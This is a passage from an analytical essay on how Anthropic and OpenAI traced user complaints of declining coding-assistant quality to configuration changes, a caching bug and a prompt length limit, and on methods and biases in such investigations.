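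OpenAI's tests covered versions from before and after the faulty release and found no decline, probably because the test machines didn't have the affected library layouts. Fitch found the difference by printing the same settings inside and outside Codex and comparing the values.

### Claude Code, March to April 2026

Six months after its first postmortem, Anthropic investigated another run of complaints, mostly about Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, 23 April 2026) identifies three changes.

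The first was deliberate. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At the high setting, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and a message in the product explained the change. Users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default.

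The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the reasons for its earlier edits are available at each turn. To make requests faster and cheaper, the service also keeps recently processed text in a cache, which it clears after a period of inactivity. Anthropic decided that when a user returned after more than an hour, the program should drop the old reasoning once, since the cache would be empty anyway. Instead, the program dropped the old reasoning at every later turn of the session. Claude kept working but gradually lost access to the reasoning behind its earlier actions, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

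Each deletion also made the next request miss the cache. Anthropic believes this is why other users complained of reaching their usage limits too quickly, so a single bug probably produced two kinds of complaint that seemed unrelated. The company fixed the bug on 10 April.

Anthropic made the third change on 16 April, when it released Opus 4.7, a model that tends to write at length. It added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

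### How three changes looked like one vague decline

The changes affected different sessions at different times. Suppose Claude Code's normal success rate is 81%. Suppose also that medium effort lowers it by 4 points in the 70% of sessions that use the default, the caching bug by 20 points in the 10% that users resume after a break, and the prompt line by 3 points in all sessions.

| 2026 | Changes in force | High effort, no breaks | Default effort, resumed session | All sessions |
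|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Lower effort | 81% | 77% | 78.2% |
| 26 March–6 April | Lower effort, caching bug | 81% | 57% | 76.2% |
| 7–9 April | Caching bug | 81% | 61% | 79.0% |
| 10–15 April | None | 81% | 81% | 81.0% |
| 16–19 April | Prompt line | 78% | 78% | 78.0% |

In early April, one user in this example would have lost nearly a third of their successes while a colleague lost none. In mid-April the first user's success rate would have recovered fully, and then both users' rates would have fallen. The overall rate moves up and down with no clear trend and never falls by more than 6%, well within a 15% threshold.

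A validator who followed Wang's steps would again have stopped at step 1, because Anthropic's internal use and evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first and so there was no measured drop to explain. If the validator had continued, the requests themselves would have looked the same, and the validator would have attributed the remaining gap to the model. That conclusion would have been especially tempting on 16 April, because Anthropic introduced the harmful prompt line and a new model on the same day. Testing the line with both models distinguished its effect from that of the new model.

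### How the engineers found the causes

In all three cases, users noticed the problems before any internal measure detected them, but some of their reports were much more useful than others. A remark that the model "feels worse" could have almost any cause, including chance. A working system hardly ever puts a Thai word in the middle of an English answer, so a single example is enough reason to look for a fault.

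User reports are more useful when the company can link them to the serving stack, as OpenAI's new feedback command did. If one type of hardware handles 5% of sessions but produces 15% of complaints, its complaint rate is about 3.4 times that of the rest. Attributing that difference to the hardware assumes that users are equally likely to complain about the same problem on any hardware, which is plausible because they can't see which hardware is serving them.

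Tests by hardware and version give cleaner evidence because the inputs stay the same. They also let a company rule out possible causes, which is how OpenAI spent much of its week. But they cover only the conditions engineers think to include. OpenAI's version tests missed the library fault, and two unrelated experiments hid Claude Code's caching bug from Anthropic's staff. One of them, a change to how the program displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions even when engineers tested the public version. Both companies responded by having more employees use exactly what customers use.

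Removing one change at a time works well when the changes act separately, but it is less reliable when they interact. Anthropic notes that the length limit reduced quality in combination with other changes to the prompt. If two lines of a prompt both limit the length of answers, removing either one may have no effect because the other still applies, and engineers would wrongly conclude that neither line lowered quality. They also have to remove suspected lines in groups.

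The 3% figure also warrants caution because it came from one of several evaluations, which raises the risk of a false alarm. The drop appeared with both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but Anthropic gives neither the number of test cases nor a margin of error. Removing one line from a prompt is a minor change, so the company didn't need strong proof before acting.

Some faults can be found without grading a model's answers. In the InfoQ report on the first Claude case, the software engineer Mike Hearn criticises the apparent absence of unit tests, which check a small piece of code against a known result. A program that picks the largest numbers from a list is either right or wrong, so testing it involves no sampling noise. Such a test would have caught the bug only if it covered the batch sizes and configurations that triggered it. The caching bug passed unit tests,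 as well as human and automated code reviews.

Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the change that had introduced the caching bug. With access to the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when using Opus 4.7 but missed it when using Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew the change was faulty, and Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless changes the reviewer would also have flagged.

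### Starting from the record of changes

Most of the faults in these cases began with a change that the company itself had made on a known date. This is a strong reason to start an AI investigation by listing everything that changed in the serving stack, including prompts, default settings and new features. Making the list takes little work, and investigators can do it without first measuring a drop in performance. On 29 August 2025, Anthropic changed its load balancing and complaints about Claude jumped. The company had no clear way to connect online reports with recent changes, and it didn't link the two events at once.

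The list will usually be long. If one of 140 switches causes a lasting fault, engineers can find it in at most eight tests by turning off half of the remaining candidates each time. This works only if there is a single fault, it appears reliably, and the switches can be turned off independently. Taken together, the Claude faults of 2025 met none of these conditions, since three of them overlapped and one appeared or disappeared depending on the batch size.

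The timing of a change can also mislead investigators. The load-balancing change of 29 August made the misrouting much worse but did not create it. If Anthropic had reversed only that change, complaints would probably have eased while 0.8% of requests still went to the wrong servers. The August rewrite of the token-selection code fixed one error and thereby exposed an older one. Investigators can use the record of changes to decide where to look first, but they still need a controlled test to establish the cause.

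A company's own record of changes also doesn't show what its customers have changed. OpenAI could list the release of compaction, but it had to examine usage data to learn that more sessions relied on it and that people were connecting more tools. The change behind Fitch's fault was in the project's records from the start, but it was listed as a security improvement, so someone investigating a loss of speed would be unlikely to check it.

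An AI company should therefore compile the record before Wang's step 1 and save the old versions while they still exist. It should not use the record as another gateway, either to skip the other tests when a date looks suspicious or to blame the users when the record shows no obvious cause.

### Which investigations become public

These three cases can't show how often complaints reflect a real fault, because companies choose which investigations to publish and have less reason to publish one that finds nothing. Suppose companies investigate 100 waves of complaints and find a fault behind 20 of them. If they publish 15 of those 20 investigations and only 2 of the other 80, then 88% of the published investigations will have found a fault, compared with 20% of all of them.

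Publishing an investigation can also earn a company goodwill. Engineers at rival companies praised or sympathised with Anthropic's team in 2025, and InfoQ (2026) reports that some commenters credited the company for its detailed account of the Claude Code problems. A company may be more willing to describe a bug it has fixed than a cost-saving change it intends to keep. Companies may never investigate faults that nobody complains about.

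The companies are also judging their own conduct. Anthropic stated in 2025 that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. Yet in March 2026 it intentionally lowered the default reasoning effort, expecting slightly worse results in return for speed. The change can be reconciled with these statements because the model's weights stayed the same and users could choose the higher setting, but answers still got worse for users who kept the default.

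Outsiders can check only a few such statements. Fitch could trace the library fault to a single change because the code of the Codex command-line program is public. Anthropic's customers cannot inspect its routers, and they know that 16% of requests were misrouted in one hour only because the company published the figure.
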